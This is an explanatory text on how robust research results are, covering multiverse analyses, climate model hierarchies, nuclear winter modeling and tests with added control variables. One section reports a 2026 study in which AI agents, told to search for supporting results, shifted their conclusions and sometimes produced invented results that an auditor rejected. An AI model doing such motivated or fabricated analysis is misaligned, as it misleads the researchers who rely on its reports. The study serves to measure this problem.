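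The same problem can exaggerate instability, because a change in results is weak evidence of fragility if the models estimate different quantities. In 2025 Ganslmeier and Vlandas published multiverse analyses in political science that found large variation in results. Auspurg reanalyzed them after specifying the quantity the models should estimate. Many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. Rohrer and colleagues caution that a multiverse analysis that mixes questions can look rigorous while concealing a lack of theory.

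They compare the multiverse to the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 1.6 percentage points for an evenly split poll of 1,000 people. The formula ignores people who refuse to answer or misunderstand the question, so the real error is usually larger, but it is still a useful baseline if readers don't take it too seriously. The spread of results across a multiverse similarly leaves out errors common to every specification, though including poor analysis options can also make it too wide.

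### The same choices in different samples

Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, found little evidence that researchers can learn from a few studies which analysis choices rarely matter and then ignore them. They used ten projects in which many laboratories had repeated a psychology experiment with the same protocol. The projects covered 211 samples and 14 outcomes, or 294 studies counting each outcome in a sample separately. The researchers varied only how to exclude participants and compute scores, and typically obtained thousands of results per study.

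In 205 of the 294 studies, or 70%, no specification produced a significant effect in the predicted direction. This gives some reassurance about null results, since most of the original projects had found average effects indistinguishable from zero. But in the other 30%, a researcher who looked for a significant effect in the predicted direction could have found at least one. If there were no effect, a single test at the usual threshold would produce such a result in about 2.5% of studies. Projects with larger grids also tended to have more studies with such a result.

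The effect of a given choice varied between laboratories. One project tested whether a mentally demanding task makes people perform worse on a second task. Excluding people with low accuracy changed the estimate most in one laboratory, while the outlier rule mattered most in another. An analyst who had studied only the second laboratory and then decided to vary only the outlier rule would have missed the most important choice in the first. The tank engineers would have made a similar mistake if they had tested the gate before the storm and then left it out.

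The share of specifications with significant effects also varied between laboratories. In one laboratory of that project, 24% of the specifications showed a significant effect in the predicted direction, while in another, 25% showed one in the opposite direction. The median across the 16 laboratories plotted was under 1%. Much of this variation may be chance, because excluding a few people can shift an estimate in a small sample. However, larger samples did not reliably have narrower spreads. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues conclude that the results of a multiverse analysis often fail to replicate in new data, so a plateau in one sample gives limited assurance about the next.

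### AI agents as analysts

Researchers can also give the same data to many analysts and record the choices they make, instead of listing the options themselves. In the best-known case (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference, and 20 of the teams found a statistically significant bias. Such projects take months or years to coordinate.

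In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the teams with AI agents built on four language models from 2025. The agents analyzed the soccer data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American survey data on television news and political views. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset, so that the agents would not disagree because they were answering different questions. The agents chose everything else, including how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which model to fit.

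Each agent also received one of five personas. One was neutral, one was skeptical of the hypothesis, and one expected it to be true. The other two instructed the agent to search for supporting results, one of them by almost any means short of fabrication. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results or serious errors in method. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

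The agents reached conflicting conclusions on all three datasets, even among the runs that passed the audit. Moving from the doubting persona to the most aggressive one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the survey data and 66 on the programming trial. Most of this shift came from telling agents to search for support, while expectations alone made only a modest difference. The audit reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. Because anyone can now easily produce many acceptable-looking analyses and publish the convenient ones, Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts and report the full spread of results.

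The same technique can test a published analysis. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study and let them choose where to depart from it. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the decisions the team had left unstated did not change its conclusion. This is better evidence of stability than a grid of specifications the team wrote itself, because the agents had to fill the gaps in the description independently.

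### Choices nobody listed

To compare the runs, Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions into fixed lists. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) found that the list for the soccer data, which had 21 slots, missed 33% of the 1,120 decisions extracted from 207 analyses. They add that Bertran's team had found a case in which an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

Balaji and colleagues built their own list from the analyses themselves, using a system called ForkSCOPE. It uses language models to read each analysis's code and report, extract individual decisions, and group the ones that are alternatives to each other. They applied it to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 by human teams. The system extracted 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 777 options at 317 decision points. Most of these points came up in only a few analyses, but 17 were contested and came up in at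 least a quarter of them.

The new list recovered at least 91% of the eleven decision points in a codebook curated by Bertran and colleagues, but 60% of the list's most frequently used decision points had no counterpart in that codebook, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached. Published descriptions would not have filled the gap, because the AI reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in their code and the human reports about 53%.

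Even the longer list explains only part of the disagreement. Balaji and colleagues used 36 of the decision points to predict the results of held-out AI analyses. The predictions accounted for about 29% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis and 8% of the variation in the size of the estimate. Human analysts' results are no easier to predict. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams examined the same question about immigration and social policy. The choices that the organizers identified explained 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

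ForkSCOPE's list is not definitive either, since repeated runs on identical input produced about 281 to 317 decision points, although the common ones were stable. The study covers one dataset, and its AI analyses all came from one language model, which may have blind spots that other analysts do not have.

A grid covers only the choices someone listed, just as a world model covers only the variables someone included. The soccer analyses allow a rough measurement of what a grid leaves out, because the agents' code records what they did whether or not anyone had listed it. A longer search of that code can find more of the missing choices, but neither it nor Sala-i-Martin's four million regressions could find a variable that the dataset lacks.

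## Model hierarchies in climate science

Climate modelers who know the physics of a process can add it to a model, even if no one has measured the variables involved, and compare runs with and without it. A *model hierarchy* organizes these comparisons. It is a family of models of the same system, ranging from a single equation to a simulation of the whole planet, in which each step adds a known process.

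### From one equation to a whole planet

The simplest climate model balances the sunlight that the Earth absorbs against the heat that it emits. Averaged over the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square meter, and the Earth reflects about 30% of that. A surface at temperature *T*, in kelvins, emits σ*T*⁴ watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives:

0.7 × 340 = σ*T*⁴

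The solution is about 255 K, or −18 °C. The real average is about 15 °C, so the model leaves out something important.

The next model adds a layer of gases that lets sunlight through but absorbs all the heat rising from the surface. The layer emits heat equally upward and downward, so the surface now receives 238 watts from the sun and another 238 from the gases, and warms to 30 °C. That is too hot, partly because the model leaves out convection, in which rising air carries heat away from the surface.

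Levi and Rothman (1985) use this model in *Nuclear winter*, a review for physicists, to show how smoke from burning cities might affect surface temperature. They add a layer of smoke that absorbs all sunlight and lets heat through. If the smoke lies above the gases, half of the sun's energy goes straight back to space as heat, and the surface cools to −39 °C. If the smoke lies below them, the gases still trap heat, and the surface cools only to 9 °C. The numbers are very rough, but they show that the cooling depends on the height of the smoke.

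Further up the hierarchy, one-dimensional models divide a single column of air into many layers and calculate radiation and convection in each. Three-dimensional models, called general circulation models, divide the whole atmosphere into a grid and calculate the winds as well. The largest, called Earth system models, also simulate the ocean, ice, vegetation and chemistry.

### Why modelers keep the simpler models

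Held argues in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005) that scientists understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones. He accepts that forecasts need the largest models, but results from those models alone don't provide that understanding. Evolution gave biologists a hierarchy of simpler organisms, and much of what they learn from bacteria and fruit flies also applies to mice and people. Climate scientists have no natural series of simpler Earths to study, so they have to build a hierarchy of models themselves.

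Held's argument is partly practical. Modelers can check some components separately, such as by comparing the code for radiation through clear air with more exact calculations based on laboratory measurements. They have no comparable check for convection and clouds, so each team improves those parts partly by trial and error. When two comprehensive models disagree, comparing their results rarely shows why, because the models differ in too many ways.

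A simpler model can isolate the cause of a difference in results. Held describes an experiment in which researchers tried three convection formulas in a model of an idealized planet with a uniform surface and no clouds. The formulas produced different patterns of tropical rain, and because the rest of the model stayed the same, the difference had to come from the convection formula.

In *A perspective on climate model hierarchies* (2017), Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that many models can't be ranked in a single order, though the word "hierarchy" suggests one. For example, a model with detailed clouds and no rotation is neither more nor less realistic overall than one with rotation and crude clouds. The paper describes six separate axes, each with its own order.

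| Axis | Simplest setting | Most realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Air at rest | Fully compressible, moving air |
| Rotation | None | The full effect of the Earth's spin |
| Ocean | The same fixed surface temperature everywhere | An ocean with currents |
| Surface | Water everywhere | Real continents and ice |
| Convection | Dry air | Moist convection simulated directly |
| Radiation | Fixed heating and cooling | Calculated across the spectrum |

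Each axis has four or five settings, which gives 6,400 combinations, and the list of axes is incomplete. Modelers choose comparisons to test a hypothesis about a particular process, rather than running every combination as an economist might with a set of regressions.

Climate scientists often test whether a result depends on a process by removing that process from the model. For example, the Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet. Melting ice may contribute by uncovering darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight, but it isn't necessary for the pattern, because the polar region still warmed faster when researchers simulated a planet covered entirely by water.

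These tests can be hard to interpret because a simple model can reproduce a pattern through a different mechanism from the one in the real climate. Surface temperatures in the North Atlantic rise and fall over several decades, and many scientists attributed these swings to changes in ocean currents. Similar swings appeared in a model that replaced the moving ocean with a still layer of water, which suggests that currents may not drive them. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that this is still disputed.

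Researchers can also look for the same mechanism at several levels of the hierarchy. An oscillation in Southern Hemisphere winds appears in a dry model, an idealized moist model and a comprehensive model, and resembles observations in each. This supports the proposed cause, an interaction between temperature contrasts and the heat that storms carry, because that interaction is present in all three models.

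### Nuclear winter, one process at a time

In a paper also called *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) studied how smoke and dust from a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would affect the climate. Later researchers repeatedly enlarged the model. The table lists how much smoke each study assumed, in millions of tonnes.

| Model | Main additions | Smoke | Cooling | Duration |
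|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column of air, 1983 | Radiation and convection over land | 225 | 30–35 °C over land | Still below normal after a year |
| Global atmosphere, 1983–84 | Winds and some effect of the ocean | 150–200 | Continental interiors far below freezing | Most runs lasted only weeks |
| Mid-1980s assessments | More realistic spread and removal of smoke | About 180 | 10–20 °C | Coldest after 10–25 days |
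| Atmosphere and ocean, 2007 | Deep ocean, and air up to 80 km | 150 | 7–8 °C global average | Still 4 °C after ten years |
| Newer atmosphere and ocean, 2019 | Smoke particles that grow | 150 | 9.5 °C global average after one year | Slight cooling for up to 15 years |

The 1983 cooling figure is for land on a planet with no ocean, while the 2007 and 2019 figures are averages over the whole Earth, most of which is covered by water. The apparent drop from over 30 °C to under 10 °C therefore mostly reflects a change in what the modelers reported. In the 2007 simulations, summers still cooled by more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and by more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia.

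The first important addition was the ocean. Soil stores about as much heat as one meter of seawater, while the mixed upper ocean is about 70 meters deep, so land cools within weeks and the ocean takes years. Turco and colleagues had already estimated this effect by running their column model with an ocean surface. Levi and Rothman report that, by this estimate, the ocean would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts. A drop of 30 °C would become about 21 °C inland and 9 °C at the coast.

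Three-dimensional models added winds. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, found that temperatures in continental interiors could still fall well below freezing within days in any season. They kept the smoke in place for one to three weeks, though their results suggested that the heated air would spread it. In another early model, smoke released at separate points cooled the ground beneath it by 30–35 °C in July but barely affected large parts of the globe until it spread out about a month later.

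By the mid-1980s, the estimated cooling had fallen to between 10 and 20 °C, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress. In 1986 Thompson and Schneider called the milder outcome "nuclear autumn". They made clear that the effects would still be large, but some in policy circles took the phrase to mean that other scientists had disproved nuclear winter. Critics expected the predicted effects to keep shrinking as modelers addressed the remaining uncertainties.

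The next additions had the opposite effect. Dark smoke absorbs sunlight, heats the air and rises. Malone and colleagues tested this by comparing smoke with an imaginary substance that absorbs no light, starting both between 2 and 5 km up. After 20 simulated days in July, ten times as much smoke remained as the other substance, because some of the smoke had risen above the rain that would have washed it out. But their model stopped at 32 km and ran for only 40 days, so it could not show how long the smoke would last.

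In 1984 Robock's much simpler model had already suggested a long effect. It was an energy-balance model, which divides the Earth into bands of latitude and calculates their heat budgets, and it needed so little computation that he could run it for four simulated years. Even though Robock assumed that the smoke would clear quickly, the cooling lasted for years, because snow and sea ice spread and reflected sunlight. Early runs of general circulation models were too short to show this, however well they represented the winds, but later runs confirmed it.

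Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, extended the modeled atmosphere to 80 km, added a full ocean and ran the model for ten years. The smoke rose into the upper stratosphere, far above the weather, and took 4.6 years to fall to about 37% of its initial amount, compared with about one year for particles from a typical volcanic eruption. The deep ocean softened the initial cooling but then prolonged it by taking years to warm up again.

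Robock and colleagues had checked the model against volcanic eruptions, and it reproduced how long volcanic particles stayed in the stratosphere. This is useful evidence, but those particles absorb little sunlight and don't lift themselves in the same way, so the check did not test the process that made the new result so different.

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the scenario with a different model and found almost the same cooling after one year, but the smoke cleared faster. Its particles stuck together, grew to more than ten times the size assumed in the 2007 model, and fell out sooner. The smoke took 3.5 years to drop to 37% of its starting amount, down from 4.6 years in the older model. After ten years, less than 2 million tonnes remained, compared with 19 million in the older model.

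The smoke in the newer model also blocked more light for its weight, so that model was 1–2 °C colder than the older one in years two to five. But it recovered sooner and was warmer by year seven. Particle growth changes how long the cooling lasts. Someone who compared only the cooling after one year might miss this, because the conclusion at that point was the same in both models.

Coupe and colleagues also changed the smoke's assumed composition, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of particle growth. The 2007 study had reduced the smoke's absorption to allow for dust and organic material, while the 2019 study assumed pure black carbon, the most absorbent part of soot. To separate the two changes, they repeated the calculation for particles that started with the older optical properties and found that growth alone would have raised the light blocked per gram by more than a third.

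### How much smoke there would be

Most of these studies treated the amount of smoke as an input. A better simulation of the ocean or the stratosphere can't correct that number, which comes from a separate calculation:

smoke = area burned × fuel per area × share of fuel that becomes smoke × share not rained out

For the outer parts of cities, the 1983 study assumed that 228,000 km² burned, with 15 kg of burnable fuel per square meter, that 4.5% of the fuel turned into smoke, and that 75% of the smoke remained after rain. This gives 115 million tonnes of smoke, more than half the total from the main fires. Each factor was uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the errors. Levi and Rothman estimated that a large war could produce from 4 to 318 million tonnes of smoke in total.

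For a large war, much of this uncertainty has little effect on the initial cooling. When the sun is overhead, the share of sunlight that gets through an absorbing layer is roughly e^(−τ), where τ is the layer's optical depth, which is proportional to the amount of smoke. At τ = 3 about 5% gets through, so doubling the smoke removes at most another 5 percentage points, compared with 19 points at τ = 0.3, where about 74% gets through.

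The National Academies' *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of their 1985 report on nuclear war, put the lower limit of this saturation at about 40–50 million tonnes of smoke over the northern middle latitudes. Below that, the cooling would weaken quickly. Similarly, in the 2007 simulations, cutting the smoke from 150 to 50 million tonnes only halved the cooling. The 1983 and 2007 studies could therefore differ by 75 million tonnes of smoke and still agree that the land would become extremely cold. Their agreement does not support the same conclusion for a smaller war, whose smoke could fall well below the limit.

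The main dispute now concerns a war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs are dropped on cities. In 2007 Toon and colleagues estimated that such a war could produce up to about 5 million tonnes of soot. In a climate simulation, that amount cooled the Earth by up to 1.25 °C. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues enlarged the model differently, by simulating the fires. In their simulation, only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 km, and the effect on climate was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

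When Reisner's team instead simulated 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, they found cooling of up to 2 °C. Both groups' models therefore produce substantial cooling when they start with the same amount of high-altitude soot. The groups disagree about whether the fires would put that much soot there. As in the water tank example, the enlargement that reversed the conclusion added a stage that comes before everything the earlier models had refined.

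The fire simulation doesn't settle the question because its result depends on its assumptions. It used the fuel available in a generic American suburb, and other cities may contain much more. The National Academies find more uncertainty about fires and their emissions than about most other physical parts of the problem, and they recommend better maps of urban fuel, new measurements of smoke and better fire models. Their committee did no modeling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling a particular war would cause.

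Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually predict severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are more doubtful. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories' interests have influenced their judgment. This possible bias is a reason to want independent tests, but it isn't evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

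Wildfires provide some evidence from outside the models. In 2017, smoke from a fire in British Columbia rose from about 12 km to above 20 km within a few weeks, which confirms that dark smoke can lift itself. After the Australian fires of 2020, isolated bubbles of smoke reached 35 km, but the National Academies report that most of the smoke stayed below about 22 km. This was probably because it contained only about 2.5% black carbon, whereas the smoke in most nuclear war simulations is 100% black carbon. City fires burn different materials and may produce darker smoke than wildfires, so the right figure is still unknown.

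Models given the same amount of soot differ in how long it lasts. For 5 million tonnes, the time for the soot to fall to 37% of its initial amount ranges from two or three years in one model to about eight in another. The Academies recommend that several teams run the same scenarios, so that researchers can separate differences between models from differences in assumed smoke.

### Nitrogen and clouds

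Adding a process to a model can change its result or leave it just as uncertain. One example is the estimate of how much carbon dioxide plants and soils will absorb. Extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, which removes some of it from the air, but warming speeds up decay in the soil, which releases more. Early models of this cycle mostly ignored nitrogen, a nutrient that limits plant growth in many places.

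Thornton and colleagues (2009), in *Carbon-nitrogen interactions regulate climate-carbon cycle feedbacks*, added nitrogen to the land part of a climate model. Limited nitrogen kept plants from making full use of the extra carbon dioxide, so they absorbed less of it. But faster decay in warmer soils also released nitrogen, which fertilized the plants. In this model, the second effect reversed a conclusion, because warming now made the land store more carbon instead of less, which slowed further warming. The first effect was still larger, so the land absorbed a smaller share of human emissions overall.

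The reversal did not hold across other models. *Carbon–concentration and carbon–climate feedbacks in CMIP6 models* (Arora et al., 2020) compared 11 Earth system models. The land's carbon gain from carbon dioxide and its carbon loss from warming were both weaker in the models that included nitrogen, but warming still caused the land to lose carbon on average across all 11. Nitrogen therefore seems to weaken both effects, while the reversal may be specific to one model.

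The second case is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The range of estimates widened as models became more detailed, from 2.1–4.7 °C in the fifth round of the international model comparison to 1.8–5.6 °C in the sixth. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka and colleagues, 2020) reports these ranges and traces the higher values mainly to low clouds outside the tropics. In the newer models, warming reduced the cover and brightness of these clouds more than in the older ones, so the clouds reflected less sunlight.

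In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for equilibrium climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. It relied on observed warming, evidence from past climates and studies of individual processes rather than simply adopting the spread of the models.

Simplifying climate models doesn't remove their disagreement about climate sensitivity. Jeevanjee and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers switched off the formulas for convection or covered the planet with water, and the spread in sensitivity was as wide as before. In an even simpler model with no rotation, changing only the size of the simulated area could alter the sensitivity by a factor of two. These results make it unlikely that continents or the convection formulas are the main source of the spread. Researchers can also now study the problem in a much smaller model.

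### What an explanation adds

Jeevanjee and colleagues think confidence in a projection requires that models agree, that they suit the question, and that scientists understand the mechanism. Agreement alone is not enough, as the philosopher Wendy Parker has also argued, because models can share errors and omissions. For example, many climate models produce a second band of tropical rain that is largely absent from observations, and many leave out the way ozone responds to warming.

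Knowing why a result persists helps researchers judge which omissions could overturn it. In both the 2007 and 2019 simulations, smoke from a large nuclear war blocked well over half of the sunlight for the first six months, and land holds too little heat to stay warm without that sunlight. A more detailed ocean model would be unlikely to prevent this initial cooling. A process that kept most of the smoke from forming, rising or absorbing sunlight could prevent it. Measurements of the fuel and smoke in burning cities would therefore test the conclusion better than refining the ocean model further.

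## Which added variables can reveal a missing one

Climate modelers can use physics to judge which omissions might overturn a result. Researchers who work with regressions often use a simpler check, adding control variables to see whether the estimate changes. If it doesn't, they conclude that they have already controlled for every *confounder*, meaning every common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome.

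This check is common in economics. Lu and White (2014), in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, found it in 23 of the 76 data-analysis papers the *American Economic Review* published in 2009. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, found that 52 of the 56 papers in another economics journal in 2023 reported robustness checks of some kind. But Lu and White showed that passing the check, as usually run, is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that an estimate has a causal meaning.

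Adding a variable can reduce bias, but it can also create or magnify it. Chen and Pearl (2015), in *Exogeneity and Robustness*, trace the belief behind the check to the false assumption that adding variables can only reduce bias. If that assumption were true, adding variables would never change a correct estimate.

One reason is that two confounders can cancel each other out, as Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfoundingSHAP*. Suppose old machinery leads to more safety inspections and more accidents at a factory, while a large safety department requests inspections and prevents accidents. If the machinery biases the estimated effect of inspections by 0.09 and the department biases it by −0.09, an analyst who controls for neither gets the right answer. Controlling only for the department leaves a bias of about 0.10.

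### Colliders and false alarms

Adding a variable can create bias even when there are no confounders. A *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, helps to show why. A *path* is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two variables can be associated if an open path connects them.

Controlling for a common cause blocks the path that runs through it. For example, ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, but the association disappears among days with the same temperature and the same number of people in the water. A collider, such as fatigue in the earlier simulation of inflammation and depression, blocks the path until the analyst controls for it.

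Both variables affected fatigue, so a cautious analyst might have left it out. Other colliders are harder to recognize. Suppose active local councils pay for more inspections and also give safety grants to factories. The councils favor factories with dangerous work when awarding grants, and these factories have more accidents. The councils have announced the grants, but the factories haven't spent the money yet, so it hasn't affected accidents. Inspectors don't consider how dangerous the work is.

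In this example, comparing inspections with accidents gives the right answer without any controls. But the grants look like a confounder, because they came before both inspections and accidents and are correlated with both. Among factories that received a grant, those without an active council are more likely to have dangerous work, because something other than a council must explain the grant. Controlling for grants therefore associates inspections with safer work and makes inspections look more effective than they are. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and each of the four hidden influences has a weight of 0.6, the estimate moves by −0.15 from its correct value.

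Chen and Pearl simulated a variable of this kind in 100,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each. Without the variable, the estimate agreed with the true effect in 94.98% of trials, close to the 95% expected with a 5% significance test. Adding it shifted the estimate in every trial. An analyst who took the shift as evidence of a missing confounder would have replaced a correct estimate with a biased one.

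*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) says that traditional textbooks would recommend controlling for such a variable. Lu and White advise against adding consequences of the supposed cause, but the grants are not a consequence of inspections, so that rule would not exclude them. Chen and Pearl say the rule can also exclude variables the analyst needs.

They propose instead that, before adding a variable, the analyst check that the assumed graph implies a correct estimate both with and without it. In a linear model, this means each set of controls must block every path between the supposed cause and the outcome except the direct arrow, and must not include any consequence of the outcome. If the estimate then shifts when the variable is added, the graph is wrong somewhere.

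### Tests that cannot fail

An estimate can also stay the same for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is correct. Let *D* be the supposed cause, *Y* the outcome and *S* the variable that the analyst adds. Chen and Pearl prove that adding *S* leaves the coefficient of *D* unchanged exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- *S* is uncorrelated with *D*, given the existing controls.
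- *S* is uncorrelated with *Y*, given *D* and the existing controls.

The reason is that the change in the coefficient is the product of two numbers:

estimate without *S* − estimate with *S* = (coefficient of *S* in the larger regression) × (coefficient of *D* in a regression of *S* on *D* and the existing controls)

If either number is zero, the estimate does not move.

The first condition rules out some tests. Suppose heavy lifting causes many accidents but inspectors ignore it, so it is unrelated to inspections. Controlling for it makes the estimate more precise but can't shift it, apart from sampling error. If a confounder is missing, the estimate will be just as wrong as before, so adding heavy lifting is a useless test even though it causes many accidents.

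Chen and Pearl find this problem in a test proposed by Lu and White, who recommend adding variables that are independent of *D* given the existing controls. That guarantees the first condition, so the test passes whether or not the analyst has missed a confounder.

### Exposing a confounder nobody measured

A useful test needs an *S* that is related to *D*. Such a variable can reveal an unmeasured confounder even if it is unrelated to that confounder.

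Suppose dangerous work now leads to both more inspections and more accidents, but nobody has recorded which factories do it. Inspectors also visit factories close to their office more often, and closeness has no other connection with accidents. A variable like closeness, which affects the outcome only through *D* and shares no hidden cause with the outcome, is an *instrumental variable*.

Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, calculates what happens when the analyst controls for it. All variables have a standard deviation of 1. The confounder affects *D* with weight *c*₁ and *Y* with weight *c*₂, and the instrument affects *D* with weight *c*₃. The bias is:

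- *c*₁*c*₂ without the instrument
- *c*₁*c*₂ / (1 − *c*₃²) with it

If dangerous work has a weight of 0.3 on both inspections and accidents, the bias before controlling for closeness is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If closeness has a weight of 0.8 on inspections, controlling for it raises the bias to 0.09/0.36 = 0.25. If the true effect of inspections is −0.30, the estimate moves from −0.21 to −0.05. The analyst doesn't know the true effect but can see this shift. If the true effect were −0.20, the estimate would move from −0.11 to 0.05 and change sign.

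The bias grows because controlling for closeness removes harmless variation in inspections, so the confounder, dangerous work, makes up a larger share of the rest. Before this adjustment, closeness accounts for 64% of the variation and dangerous work for 9%. Among equally close factories, only 36% of the original variation remains, and dangerous work accounts for a quarter of it.

The estimate can change because inspections are a collider, meaning that closeness and dangerous work both cause them. The regression compares factories with the same number of inspections. Among those, a factory far from the office is more likely to do dangerous work, since something other than closeness must have brought the inspectors there. Closeness therefore becomes associated with accidents, and the second condition for an unchanged estimate no longer holds.

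Chen and Pearl's Theorem 5 gives conditions under which adding a variable reveals a missing one. The assumed graph must imply that the estimate is correct both with and without the added variable, and the missing variable must be a common cause of *D* and *Y* that biases both estimates. Adding the variable will then shift the estimate if, in reality, a path leads from it into *D* and the existing controls do not block that path. The only exception is when different influences cancel exactly.

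In real samples, the added variable must also affect *D* strongly. With the same confounder, the bias changes as follows:

| Weight of the added variable on *D* | Bias before | Bias after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

With 1,000 factories, the change in the first row would be far too small to distinguish from sampling error.

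The test depends on data from real factories, where unrecorded dangerous work still affected inspections and accidents. A simulation contains no trace of a process that its builders left out. In the water tank example, adding rain to the model could have revealed the upstream gate only if the engineers had also compared the model's predictions with water levels measured in storms when the gate opened.

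### Why the added variable should not stay

A variable that works well in this test can make the final estimate worse. In the factory example, the analyst should add closeness to look for a shift and then remove it, because the estimate without it is nearer the truth. Under stronger assumptions, researchers can also use the size of a shift to estimate the remaining bias.

When a hidden confounder remains, controlling for the variables that best predict who receives a treatment can amplify the confounder's bias the most. Pearl therefore recommends giving priority to variables that matter for the outcome. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) likewise warns that controls with strong links to treatment and weak links to the outcome can amplify bias severely. Yet researchers have commonly been advised to control for whatever predicts treatment, even if it doesn't predict the outcome, and Pearl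 quotes medical and statistical guides that recommend this.

Many real controls measure a confounder imperfectly, so removing them isn't always right. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, consider measures such as a poverty index, which only partly captures a person's social and economic position. They show that the bias left after controlling for such a measure grows as the measure's association with the supposed cause strengthens, provided the unexplained variation in that cause stays the same.

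As an example, Dalal and colleagues predicted who smoked in the United States from age, race, education and poverty, then calculated how often the prediction ranked a randomly chosen smoker above a randomly chosen nonsmoker. This rose from 61% for men and 65% for women in 1971–74 to about 70% for both in 2015–16. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer are more sensitive to hidden confounding in recent data. This does not cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

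### How often the right addition finds the problem

Chen and Pearl tested their theorem on another 100,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations. The variables had no real-world meaning, but a factory example can illustrate the setup. Machinery age affects accidents, and it affects inspections only through a risk score the inspectors use. Workers' complaints also lead to inspections, and the analyst assumes they have no other connection with accidents. Controlling for either age or the risk score should then be enough to estimate the effect of inspections on accidents. In reality, a hidden factor drives both complaints and accidents, so every estimate that leaves out complaints is biased.

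| Already controlled for | Added | Trials in which the test found a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery age | Risk score | 80.40% |
| Risk score | Machinery age | 5.07% |
| Machinery age and risk score | Complaints | 100% |
| Machinery age and complaints | Risk score | 5.01% |

The first two tests end with the same regression, but only the one that adds the risk score is useful. The risk score directly affects inspections, so adding it amplifies the hidden bias. Once the regression controls for the risk score, machinery age is unrelated to inspections, so adding it can't change the estimate. The 5.07% is roughly the false alarm rate of a 5% significance test.

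If the estimate does not shift in the first test, the odds of such a confounder fall to about a fifth of their previous value, because the estimate stays unchanged in 19.6% of trials with the confounder and about 95% of trials without it. In the second test, an unchanged estimate does not change the odds. The 80% detection rate applies to this simulation, in which all the direct effects were fairly strong. It would be lower for a weaker confounder or a weaker link to inspections.

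The plateau in the last row deserves some trust. Once the analyst has controlled for machinery age and complaints, adding the risk score rarely shifts the estimate, and the estimate agreed with the true effect in 95.11% of trials. Adding the score usually revealed the omission when complaints were missing, so it had a good chance of revealing another hidden common cause.

### What the analyst must already know

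The analyst has to know something about the causes before running the test, because the data alone can't distinguish an instrument from a confounder. Pearl notes that if a hidden confounder may exist, any pattern of data that fits a graph in which *S* affects only *D* also fits one in which *S* affects both *D* and *Y*. A shift after adding *S* could therefore mean that *S* is a confounder, or that it is an instrument and has amplified the bias from something else. The analyst would keep *S* in the regression in the first case and remove it in the second.

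The two effects can also cancel. Suppose closeness to the inspectors' office does affect accidents, with a weight of 0.2, perhaps because the office is in a crowded industrial district. By Pearl's formulas, the original bias is then 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25. Controlling for closeness removes the 0.16 it contributed but amplifies the bias from dangerous work from 0.09 to 0.25. The total bias is 0.25 either way, so the estimate does not change even though it is badly wrong. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but weights near 0.2 would also produce a shift too small to notice in many samples.

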